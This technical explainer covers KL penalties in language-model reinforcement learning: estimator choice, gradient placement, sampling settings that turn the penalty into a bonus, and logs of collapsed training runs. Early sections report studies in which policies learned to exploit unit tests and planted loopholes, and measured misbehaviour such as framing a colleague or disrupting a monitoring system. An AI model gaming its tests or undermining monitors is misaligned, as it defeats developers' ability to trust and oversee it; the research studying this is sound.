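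Golechha and colleagues also tested whether the trained models behaved worse elsewhere, for instance by framing a colleague or disrupting a monitoring system. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved at an average rate of 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with a beta of 0.02. The June follow-up found significantly more misbehaviour without the penalty. But a run that kept the penalty and added another term to the reward also had a high rate, so the penalty alone does not explain the difference.

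Real training environments may be harder to exploit than this one, where the same three tricks worked on every problem and a policy could memorise them. However, Anthropic had found these tricks in its own production environments. In some of the longer runs, the policy apparently collapsed. The reward fell almost to zero and recovered only when the policy learned to exploit the tests again. The researchers have no explanation for this.

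### Wording and plans

One explanation for results like these is that a KL penalty restrains a policy's wording more than its plans. The penalty would work roughly sentence by sentence, keeping the policy from writing gibberish but having little influence on what the sentences lead up to. The policy could then write fluent paragraphs that end in a blatant exploit.

The arithmetic of KL partly supports this. Suppose the reference starts on a certain exploit in 1% of its attempts. A policy that always starts on the exploit, and then continues as the reference would, has a KL of log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, no matter how long the reply is. A new verbal habit that adds 0.05 nats per token adds 100 nats over a reply of 2,000 tokens. The penalty for the habit is more than twenty times as large, although the exploit matters far more to the developer.

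The penalty still constrains plans. The sum over tokens equals the KL between the policy's and the reference model's distributions over whole texts, and grouping those texts by the plan they follow cannot increase the divergence. The KL of the texts therefore limits how much the frequency of any plan can change. To go from using a plan once in a million attempts to using it every time, a policy needs a KL of at least 13.8 nats, however ordinary its sentences are. Plans, like words, require less KL when they are already likely under the reference model. In the Institute's runs, the prompt itself made the exploits more likely under that model.

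Another reply is that staying close to a model trained on human text makes bizarre strategies less likely. Such a policy mostly tries variations on what has already worked and seldom jumps to an extreme solution that no one has tried. This reduces the risk without removing it, and it is less reassuring for agents that use tools. For those agents, developers want to limit the change in outcomes, but the usual penalty measures the change in the policy's choices. The two can differ widely, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose simulation.

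### Staying close without a penalty

Training on a model's own samples limits drift even if beta is zero. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of answers. They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the settings, to compare models that did equally well on the new task. The models trained with GRPO kept nearly the same scores on six benchmarks of older skills, while the scores of those trained with supervised fine-tuning fell a lot, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

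Forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this as the KL from the starting model to the trained one on the new task, the reverse of the order used in the KL penalty. In a small image-recognition experiment, a quadratic curve in this KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the model. For the language models, it accounted for 71%.

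A small example shows why the two methods move the model different distances from the reference. Suppose the starting model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training on its own samples rewards both correct answers and they keep their proportions, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The KL to the reference is then log(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats, the lowest possible for a policy that is always right. If the model instead learns to imitate a data set that contains only the second answer, the KL is log(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats.

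To test this account, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels in the image experiment would lead to the smallest KL, and trained a model to imitate them. This model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, so staying close to the starting model protects old skills, whether or not the training uses reinforcement learning. They also tested whether reinforcement learning's advantage came from learning from wrong answers, which imitation does not do. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers stayed just as close to the starting model.

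The finding weakens the case for a penalty as protection against forgetting, but it is not about reward hacking. If a loophole is the most probable way to pass a test, the closest policy that always passes will mostly use the loophole. "Close" also means close compared with imitation. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL kept growing with the number of steps. Lambert shows a milder case, a GRPO run of about a million episodes on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with a beta of 0. The KL to the reference rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed, a pattern he considers healthy.

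### What developers of open models do

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 gives a KL coefficient of 0.001. When the reward is 0 or 1, a coefficient this small barely limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model to gain a point. Its main effect is to favour the correct answers that were already more likely under the reference model. The policy that Deng and colleagues trained with the same coefficient still learned the planted loophole. The 2025 paper on GSPO, a variant of GRPO from Alibaba's Qwen team, leaves the KL term out of its formulas for brevity, so the omission doesn't show that the team trained without a penalty.

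*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes training on mathematics, science, code and tool use. The algorithm it builds on had a KL term, and the developers removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". They kept a different safeguard, which drops tokens whose probabilities in the sampler and the trainer differ by more than a factor of two. (The formula calls this factor beta, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

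The GLM-5 team still worried about drift, having found that training for one goal after another can gradually erode earlier skills. It added a final stage in which checkpoints from earlier stages serve as teachers. The policy writes replies, and each token's advantage is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the policy. Averaged over the policy's replies, this is the negative KL divergence from the policy to the teacher. The final stage therefore pulls the policy towards its earlier versions, much as a KL penalty would, but only after those versions have learned the skills worth keeping.

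*Kimi K3* (2026) describes Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter model. According to Lambert, neither K3 nor its predecessor K2 was trained with a KL penalty or a reference policy. A month before the K3 report appeared, Golechha and colleagues listed Kimi among the open models that do have a KL-style penalty or an essentially equivalent per-token term. The two accounts may refer to different things. A term that discourages large changes from a recent copy of the policy looks very similar in a formula to a KL penalty against a reference policy, but it does not tie the policy to its starting point.

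In the first version of their paper, Ivison and colleagues report that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but gave lower reward overall than training without one. They set beta to zero in the final recipe. They describe the result in one sentence, without the penalty's value or any curves, so readers can learn the direction of the trade-off but not its size.

The collapses in these runs had little to do with loopholes. Training often broke down after about 300 steps, and the instability increased once the agent had taken more than ten turns in a task. It did not appear in pilot experiments with fewer than five turns. The researchers attributed it to numerical differences between sampler and trainer, long interactions and overloaded computers. Larger groups of replies, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer and a limit on the gap between sampler and trainer all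 helped. None of these holds the policy near its starting point. With this recipe, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 33.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 21.0% before training.

### Dropping the penalty or keeping it

The case for dropping the penalty is strongest when the tests are hard to fool and the starting model rarely succeeds. A beta large enough to block a rare exploit also blocks equally rare correct solutions, which training is meant to find. Dropping the penalty also saves the computation needed to score every reply with a second model. Lambert adds that in long tasks with tools, the drift that now causes failures is between the sampler and the trainer, which a penalty on drift from the starting model does not directly address.

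The main argument for keeping the KL penalty is that it can preserve qualities the tests do not measure. A unit test does not reward readable code comments or skills in other subjects, so without a penalty nothing in the reward discourages the policy from losing them. A penalty can also make the policy slower to discover exploits, as in the Institute's March runs, which gives developers more time to notice and fix them. Many automatic rewards are also not purely mechanical. The GLM-5 team used judge models for some of its pass-or-fail rewards, and a judge can be wrong in the same ways as a reward model. With the weak grader that Ackermann and colleagues used for school mathematics, a KL penalty prevented a steep fall in true accuracy, although gradient regularisation worked better.

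Whether to use a penalty therefore depends mainly on how good the check is. With a sound check, a penalty mostly lowers reward. With a check that has an easy loophole, a small penalty does not help much, and a large one prevents learning. A penalty seems most useful when exploits are rare under the reference model and good solutions are fairly common.

Published recipes are weak evidence on this question because they seldom compare a team's chosen settings with alternatives. GLM-5's developers changed several parts of their algorithm and do not report a run in which only the KL term differs. Teams also choose settings by benchmark scores, and a setting that raises those scores may still produce more exploits in training. Few teams look for exploits as Ivison and colleagues did, and even they checked only benchmark runs after training and did not include a model trained with the penalty.

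The recipes also come only from developers who publish them. Golechha and colleagues note that early papers on training with human and AI feedback included a KL penalty, but no one outside the closed companies knows whether they still use one. The trend among open models towards a beta of zero shows that a strong model can be trained without the penalty, but not what the closed companies do or how often their policies exploit the tests.

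## How the KL penalty is computed, and how a policy can exploit the computation

Developers can't compute the KL penalty exactly, because the KL between two language models is an average over every possible reply, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^2500 different replies of 500 tokens. Training software therefore estimates the KL from replies that the policy has just written. Published recipes differ in which formula they use for the estimate and where they apply it. One ordinary-looking combination has no effect on average, and another can push the policy away from the reference. Under some sampling settings, the policy can also earn reward from the penalty itself.

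### Three estimators

The usual formulas go back to Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), a blog post. Let r be the probability of a sampled text under the reference divided by its probability under the policy (so r is a ratio here, not the reward). Then

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ · (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r.

The table applies them to the four replies of the first section's example, whose true KL is 0.57 nats.

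| Reply | Probability under the policy | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes! | 0.48 | 0.21 | 1.57 | 1.23 | 0.78 |
| Yes. | 0.32 | 1.25 | −0.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| No! | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| No. | 0.08 | 5.00 | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Average over the policy's replies | | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

An estimator is unbiased if its average over the policy's replies equals the true KL. k1 is unbiased because it is the log-ratio that KL averages, but single values can be negative. k2 is a square, so it can't be negative, but it is biased. k3 is unbiased and never negative. The ratio r averages 1 because multiplying each r by the policy's probability gives the reference's probabilities, which add up to 1. The term r − 1 that k3 adds to k1 therefore averages zero, which keeps k3 unbiased. k3 can't be negative because log r is never larger than r − 1. In the example,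 k3 also varies less from reply to reply than k1, with a standard deviation of 0.65 against 1.04.

k3 has this advantage only while the two models are close. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, drew 10,000 samples from a narrow normal distribution and estimated its KL to a wider one, which was 1.13 nats. In four runs, k1 gave 1.13 every time, while k3 gave values between 0.66 and 0.98. The variance of k3 is infinite here because r becomes enormous in regions where the narrow distribution has almost no probability. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the variance stays finite, but it can still be very large. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the policy gives it one in a million. When the token is drawn, k3 is about 9,990, but this happens only once in a million draws, so the token adds about 0.01 to the average. Most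 batches don't contain the token, and the occasional batch that does has a huge spike in its KL estimate.

The software can get a steadier estimate by computing the KL over the whole vocabulary at each position in a sampled reply, instead of using only the token that was drawn. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* develops a Rao–Blackwellized estimator of this type. It requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory, so most training software uses k1, k2 or k3.

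### An unbiased value can have a biased gradient

Training uses the KL through its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights would raise the KL fastest. Software can obtain this gradient in two ways. If the KL estimate is in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, the software differentiates the estimate's formula. If the estimate is in the reward, the software treats it as a fixed number and subtracts beta times that number from the reward. The ordinary reinforcement learning update then produces the gradient.

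Neither is right for every estimator, because the policy enters the KL twice. It determines the value of the estimate for a given text, and it also determines how often that text appears. Writing k for any of the estimators and ∇ for the gradient, the product rule gives

∇ E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π].

The first term is what the software computes when k is in the loss, and the second is what it computes when k is in the reward. For k1, the reference drops out of the first term, because its probabilities do not depend on the policy's weights. What remains is

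E[∇k1] = Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities add up to 1, so their changes cancel. Putting k1 in the loss therefore has no effect on average, whatever the value of beta, and only adds noise. The entire gradient comes from the second term, so k1 belongs in the reward.

k2 has the opposite property. Its value is biased, but differentiating it gives k1 · ∇log π, exactly the term that k1 produces in the reward. Differentiating k3 gives (1 − r) · ∇log π, and the average of this is the gradient of the KL with the two models swapped, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the resulting regularisation incidental. It comes entirely from the term r − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by zero would leave an unbiased estimate of the KL and no penalty at all.

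In the example, the reference gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, and the policy gives it 0.8. The table shows how strongly each version pushes the log-odds of "Yes" back towards the reference on average, before multiplying by beta.

| Estimator and placement | Average push towards the reference |
|---|---|
| Exact gradient of the KL | 0.22 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.22 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.22 |
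| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.30 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.08 |

k3 in the reward pushes the policy further away. The value of k3 is 0.10 for "Yes" and 0.58 for "No", so the policy loses more reward when it writes "No", the token it already writes too rarely. Using k3 in both places gives 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22, the correct result, as the product rule requires. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes another repair, called k3+, which shows developers the value of k3 but trains with the gradient of k2.

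k3 in the loss is the standard form of the penalty in GRPO, so its errors matter most. Liu and colleagues compare the factors that multiply ∇log π. The correct factor is the log-ratio, which is 6.9 for a text that the policy has made a thousand times more probable. With k3 the factor is 1 − r, which can never exceed 1. For a text that the policy has made a thousand times less probable, the correct factor is −6.9 and the k3 factor is −999. The penalty is thus weak against new habits and violent about abandoned ones.

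That weakness is serious for rare exploits. With the correct KL and a beta of 0.2, the earlier exploit, which scored 2 points and had a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, made up 2.2% of the optimal policy's outputs. Tang and Munos give the optimal policy for the swapped KL as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − reward(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the same exploit and the same beta, this formula gives 90%. The swapped KL charges the policy only for neglecting the reference's usual texts, and it hardly matters how improbable the replacement was. A correct but rare proof would benefit equally. The calculation assumes that a single choice decides between the exploit and an ordinary reply, and that training reaches the optimum. Even so, experiments with GRPO's standard penalty do not necessarily test the penalty that the theorems describe.

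### Tokens and whole texts

Software usually applies these formulas to each token and adds the results. For k1, this doesn't change the value, but it does change the gradient when the estimate is in the loss. Suppose starting a sentence with "However" leads the policy into passages where it drifts by 5 nats. A token-level loss adjusts the tokens in those passages but doesn't penalize "However" for the 5 nats. Putting k1 in the reward does, because the update credits each token with the rewards that follow it.

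Tang and Munos show that a sum of token-level k2 losses gives only part of the gradient. This qualifies Liu and colleagues' claim that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are interchangeable. Their proof treats the whole reply as one action, so it applies to k2 computed on the log-ratio of the whole text.

Applying k3 to whole texts doesn't solve the problem, because r can become very large. A text whose log-probability is 20 nats lower under the policy than under the reference would have an r of 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes this problem for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes and are easier to score as a whole. In its Sudoku experiment, k2 was the most robust of the three estimators.

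### What the choice does to training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using betas of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. A program checked the final answers. The policy wrote five replies of up to 1,024 tokens for each problem, and every update used fresh samples.

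Training was stable with k1 in the reward, but with k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every beta. A penalty that can push the policy away from the reference would explain the collapse. Putting k3 in the reward also produced the largest error in a tiny model of binary sequences, for which Shah and colleagues could compute the exact gradient.

Putting k1 in the loss made Llama unstable at every beta except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at some betas, but a figure caption lists 0.1 as one of them while the text lists it as stable. The researchers suggest that the added noise causes the instability. But noise should do more damage as beta grows, and Llama's only stable run was at the second-lowest beta, so chance probably played a part too.

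k3 in the loss trained stably at every beta but gave worse models than k1 in the reward. For Qwen at a beta of 0.05, k1 in the reward scored 6% higher on mathematics, in relative terms, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in the training data. For Llama, the advantages were 16% and 4%. In a further test with Qwen at a beta of 0.1, using either estimator in both places also beat k3 in the loss. That supports the researchers' explanation that the correct gradient is what helps, since k3 itself did well once its gradient was right.

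Liu and colleagues got a different result when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a much larger beta, 0.5. The table shows average scores in per cent.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 |

Using k1 in the loss was about as good as using no penalty, as the derivation predicts. Late in training, however, the policy suddenly drifted much further from the reference than it did without a penalty. The k2 version, which has the correct gradient, kept the policy closest to the reference and scored slightly lower than k3. Liu and colleagues prefer k2 for its stability, but their benchmark results mostly show how much a strong penalty lowers scores when the reward is reliable.

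The two experiments are hard to reconcile. Shah and colleagues found that performance fell as beta rose, so if k3 in the loss scored higher for Liu and colleagues because it constrains the policy less, it should have scored higher for Shah and colleagues too. However, equal betas do not guarantee equally strong penalties, particularly when one penalty is in the reward and the other is in the loss. Shah and colleagues found no explanation in the policies' entropy or in their KL with the models swapped.

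Tang and Munos avoided this difficulty by comparing rewards at equal KL. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a beta of 0.001. The correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave almost the same reward at each KL, as expected near the reference, where the two orders of KL are nearly equal. Using k1 in the loss required the most KL for a given reward. To test behaviour further from the reference, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. The correct token-level gradient reduced the KL steadily, but k3 in the loss reduced it only a little. Gradients that also included the effect on later tokens reduced the KL fastest.

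The choice of estimator therefore seems to matter little for a short run that stays near its starting point, but a good deal for a long one. These experiments used answer checks that are hard to fool and did not measure reward hacking, so they do not show whether a policy trained with k3 in the loss exploits a faulty reward more often, as the calculation with the rare exploit suggests.

### When the samples are out of date

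Large training systems often update the policy on texts from an older copy of it. In that case, none of the four settings gives an unbiased gradient of the KL between whole texts. Putting k1 in the loss has no effect on average when the texts are the policy's own, because its gradients cancel, but it does harm when they come from an older copy. Minimising k1 then lowers the probability of whatever that copy wrote, which drives the policy away from that copy.

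Shah and colleagues tested such delays by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The sampler lagged by up to 5, 10 or 20 updates, and beta was only 0.005. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on mathematics at a lag of 10, and k1 in the reward again gave the better final model. Even this very small penalty clearly helped, by preventing training failure rather than by protecting against a faulty reward. On a code-reasoning task with fresh samples, however, training without a penalty worked best.

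Importance weights can correct the KL penalty when samples come from an older policy. When k1 is in the reward, the penalty is part of the advantage, which PPO multiplies by its probability ratio. A separate KL loss needs its own importance weight, which implementations commonly omit, according to Liu and colleagues.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes a version of GRPO that includes it. The developers multiply k3 for each token by w, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one:

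corrected estimate = w · (r − 1 − log r).

This correction adjusts for the age of the samples, but it would be worth making even if every sample were fresh. Because w contains the current policy's probability, the software now differentiates both places where the policy enters the KL. In the derivative, the terms with r cancel and the factor in front of ∇log π becomes w · k1. For a token that the policy has made a thousand times less probable than it is under the reference, with w equal to 1, the factor is −6.9 instead of −999. DeepSeek's developers had identified such huge factors as a source of noisy updates that gradually degrade the policy's texts.

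The correction still works token by token, so it does not account for the old policy having also written the preceding text, and it does not penalize a token for the drift that follows. Weighting whole texts would fix the first problem, but those weights vary too much to be practical for long replies. The developers give no measurements of the correction by itself. They report that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

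### Earning reward from the penalty

An average of k1 can be negative only if the texts come from a different distribution than the one the software uses to compute k1. Common generation settings create this mismatch by changing the probabilities from which the sampler draws, while the software still computes k1 from the unchanged ones. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, written for its reinforcement learning library TRL, warns that a negative average turns the penalty into a bonus. A policy that earns this bonus is hacking the reward, although the fault lies in the penalty and the reward model may be perfect.

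Top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens, is one such setting. Suppose k is 2, and the reference gives the two leading tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. The policy gives them 0.3 and 0.2 and spreads the other 0.5 thinly over thousands of tokens. The sampler then draws only the two leading tokens, 60% and 40% of the time. Their log-ratios are log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 and log(0.2/0.3) = −0.41, which average −0.58 nats. With a beta of 0.1, the KL term adds 5.8 points to the reward for a 100-token reply, though the text is almost what the reference would have produced under the same setting. The policy's true KL to the reference is positive, because half of the policy's probability is on tokens that the sampler never draws.

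A minimum length has a more drastic effect. To enforce it, the sampler forbids the token that ends the text until the reply is long enough. Suppose the policy gives this end token a probability of 99% and the reference gives it 1%. All other tokens together then have 1% under the policy and 99% under the reference. If they keep their relative proportions, each forced token has a log-ratio of

log(0.01 / 0.99) = −4.6 nats.

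Over twenty forced tokens, the KL estimate adds up to −92 nats, which raises the policy's reward by 9.2 points when beta is 0.1. The reward rises even though the sampler has removed the end token and so draws these tokens from the same distribution as it would with the reference.

Hugging Face's FAQ describes this case in reverse, with a very low probability on the end token and very high ones on all others. That cannot produce the bonus, because if the policy lowers the end token from 1% to zero, the other tokens become slightly more probable than under the reference, and k1 is slightly positive. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a user quotes a different wording of the same FAQ that gives the end token the high probability, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

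The third case is padding. Replies in a batch have different lengths, so the software fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens, which the policy did not choose. If the software includes these tokens in the KL, the policy can raise its reward by giving them very low probabilities. A padding token with probability 0.0001 under the policy and 0.1 under the reference contributes −6.9 nats, so a hundred of them add 69 to the reward at a beta of 0.1. Short replies get the most padding, so the bug also rewards brevity. It is easy to make with models such as GPT-2 that have no padding token of their own. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an article on Hugging Face's website, explains that developers commonly reuse the end token for padding, so the policy chooses that token once, to end the reply, and the software adds the later copies.

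Training could find these bonuses because each update credits earlier tokens with the rewards that follow them. Under a minimum length, for example, the policy could learn to open with a short sentence that already looks finished, after which it gives ending the text a much higher probability than the reference does. However, the update makes a forced token more probable if it scores above the baseline, which shrinks the bonus. Hugging Face's FAQ warns that such a bug can be much easier to exploit than the reward function is to learn, but it does not describe a particular run.

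Replacing k1 with k3 removes the bonus without making the estimate right. For a forced token in the minimum-length case, r is 0.99/0.01 = 99, so

k3 = 99 − 1 − 4.6 = 93.4.

With a beta of 0.1, k3 penalizes the policy by 187 points for twenty such tokens, while k1 rewards it by 9.2 points for the same text. The real KL at each of these positions is 4.5 nats. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is still never negative on tokens from another source, but it no longer estimates either KL. A k3 curve can therefore hide a mismatch between the policy and the source of the tokens, which a negative k1 curve would have revealed.

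For texts that do come from the policy, k1's negative values are needed to balance its positive ones. Removing them from the reward by switching to k3 produced the worst results in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. *MDPO* (2025), another paper on diffusion language models, rejects k1 because its negative values might reward the model for "negative divergences", but this worry is misplaced for texts from the policy. The paper uses k2 instead, which has the right gradient when it is in the loss, though for a different reason.

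The simplest remedy is to sample from the policy's unmodified distribution. Hugging Face recommends turning off top-k sampling and the minimum length, and setting top-p to 1.0, which turns off top-p sampling, a related method that keeps only the most probable tokens up to a given total probability. The sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution, should be 1 for the same reason, unless the software applies the same temperature when it computes the log-probabilities. Padding tokens should be masked out of the sum.

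Some developers want to keep top-p sampling because it prevents the policy from learning from very improbable tokens. DeepSeek's developers record which tokens the sampler excluded at each position and exclude the same ones when they compute the policy's probabilities in training. In the top-k example, excluding the same tokens for both models would give the policy probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the reference probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The KL would then be 0.01 nats, which correctly reflects how little the texts have changed.

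With k1, a developer can detect the problem in the training log. The estimate for a single text can be negative in normal training, but the average over a large batch should not be clearly negative. If the estimates for single texts have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average of 512 texts has a standard error of 0.13, so chance cannot explain an average of −2. Small numerical differences between sampler and trainer also violate the assumption behind the estimate, but they rarely shift the average this far in a healthy run.

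## Logs of training runs that collapsed

In a healthy run, the sampler and the trainer give nearly the same probabilities. Starting in August 2025, several teams published logs of runs in which these probabilities differed more than expected. In some of those runs, the difference grew until a policy that had been improving for hundreds of steps lost its skills.

### Where the gap comes from

The rounding errors behind the gap can be large in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, where 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice to 256 therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Precision* that the sampler writes one token at a time while the trainer processes a whole reply in parallel, so they add numbers in different orders. According to Zheng and colleagues, even the sampler alone can give different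 outputs for the same input, because developers usually turn off the slower routines that keep the rest of the batch from affecting the results.

Quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to make sampling faster, adds to the gap. In the arithmetic-puzzle runs of Li and colleagues, the numerical gap was below 0.001 nats per token with a BF16 sampler and about 0.02 with an 8-bit one. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that with 8-bit sampling and BF16 training, larger mixture-of-experts models had larger gaps. Using the same 8-bit format for both sampling and training removed the part of the gap that came from quantization.

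Small rounding differences matter most where the model makes an all-or-nothing choice, such as which experts process a token. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found larger gaps in two mixture-of-experts models than in an ordinary dense one. In GLM-5, a component called the indexer also makes such a choice when it selects the 2,048 earlier entries that each token may attend to. When the developers used fast selection routines whose results varied from run to run, performance dropped drastically after a few steps and entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, fell sharply. *GLM-5* reports that a slightly slower routine with repeatable results solved the problem.

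The gap is also uneven across tokens, and rare tokens account for most of it. *Taming the Tail* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the difference in log-probability that is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is because rounding errors shift a token's odds, which hardly changes a probability already close to 1. If the odds rise by 10.5%, a token with probability 0.99 gets an importance weight of 1.001, while a token with probability 0.001 gets 1.105.

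Delayed sampling adds a second gap. In systems that keep sampling while training continues, a single long reply can contain passages from several versions of the policy. Some gaps are only reporting errors. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the version of vLLM they used did not return the adjusted probabilities from which it drew tokens, and they wrote a patch to return them.

### Runs that improved and then failed

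Yao and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in August 2025 with the post *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, with vLLM as the sampler and FSDP as the trainer. vLLM gave certain tokens a probability of 1 while FSDP gave them 0, although both had loaded the same weights. The researchers proposed capped importance weights as a correction, and within weeks several open training frameworks included them.

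A month later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described four failed runs in *When Speed Kills Stability*. They had trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO to solve problems over several turns using tools. Each step used 64 prompts with 16 replies each, and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 0.000001. All four runs learned steadily for a time. Then the gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch pushes on the weights, exploded and the policy collapsed. The usual fixes did not help. Some runs made four updates per batch and others made only one. Because even the runs with one update failed, the researchers began to suspect the software underneath the algorithm.

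Liu and colleagues describe the failure as a vicious cycle that is especially severe in reasoning and in agents. The generation program and the trainer disagree most about rare tokens. These tokens also produce large gradients, because the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the token's probability p is small. A bad update can lead the policy to write more tokens to which the trainer assigns low probability, so the next batch contains more disagreement and leads to a worse update. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw part of this pattern in their own runs, where the trainer's probabilities for newly written tokens gradually declined as the gap widened. The cycle is still an interpretation, and a later revision of *When Speed Kills Stability* limits its claims to the runs that support them and corrects several derivations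 and readings of the graphs.

*Every Step Evolves* (Ling Team, 2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, includes a theorem about similar growth, in which the KL between sampler and trainer increases by at least a fixed percentage at every step under certain conditions. At 1% per step, it would double every 70 steps and reach about twenty times its initial value after 300. In the team's training run with plain GRPO, the gradient norm and the gap between sampler and trainer both rose quickly, though this does not establish that the theorem's conditions held.

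### Mismatch that grows with optimisation

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed logs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with one update per batch, so stale samples cannot explain the collapse. They computed each reply's log-probability under the sampler and under the trainer, and averaged the absolute difference over the batch. In the 4B run, this average began to rise at about step 300, when accuracy on held-out problems began to fall. The gradient norm was already climbing. A model that has learned most of its training problems should have less left to learn from them, so the researchers concluded that the extra gradient was mostly noise.

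Lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its value kept the mismatch small for far longer. The paper argues that if the mismatch came only from rounding, it should not depend on the size of the updates. It suggests that training moves the weights into regions where small numerical differences have large effects, but leaves this as an open question. Switching from BF16 to FP16, a format with finer resolution, did not prevent the collapse. If the collapse came from the policy seeing the same problems too often, training on a quarter of the problems should have made it happen sooner, but it did not.

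By a standard argument, smaller updates should help because the progress from one step is roughly proportional to the learning rate η, while the harm from random noise is proportional to η². Reducing η tenfold cuts the progress per step to a tenth and the harm per step to a hundredth. Covering the same distance then takes ten times as many steps, so the total harm falls to a tenth. The argument works less well for a systematic error in the gradient, because its main effect shrinks only in proportion to η, as progress does.

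Using a lower learning rate from the start slows early learning, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a signal for when to reduce it. Around step 100, the average reply in both models grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps. They prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the reply length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value.

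| Model | Sudden growth in length | Interval between reductions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 125 steps | stable |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 204 steps | stable, slightly better |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | step 110 | 250 steps | collapse, only later |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | step 90 | 160 steps | best result |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | step 90 | 204 steps | accuracy declined on one benchmark |

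The recommended interval is 1.8 times the step at which the length surges. This number comes from the same two models used to test it, so it may not carry over to other models or tasks.

In 40-step runs by Li and colleagues, the numerical gap from an 8-bit sampler stayed constant, while the gap from stale weights grew about a hundredfold. They therefore treat numerical error as a nearly fixed bias and staleness as self-reinforcing. But Zhang and colleagues saw the mismatch grow without stale samples, and only after about 300 steps, so the 40-step runs may have ended before the numerical gap could grow.

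### What moved before the reward fell

Developers can log many of these quantities with little overhead. *Training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for the Swift training framework, lists the KL between sampler and trainer, the average importance weight (which should be close to 1), the share of weights changed by a cap or mask, and the effective sample size. Swift has an option to record them without applying any correction. The published runs differ in which signals moved and how early.

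| Run | Signal | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B-Base | gradient norm | exploded suddenly, with the collapse |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | reply length | tripled about 200 steps before accuracy fell |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | sampler-trainer gap | rose at about the time accuracy fell |
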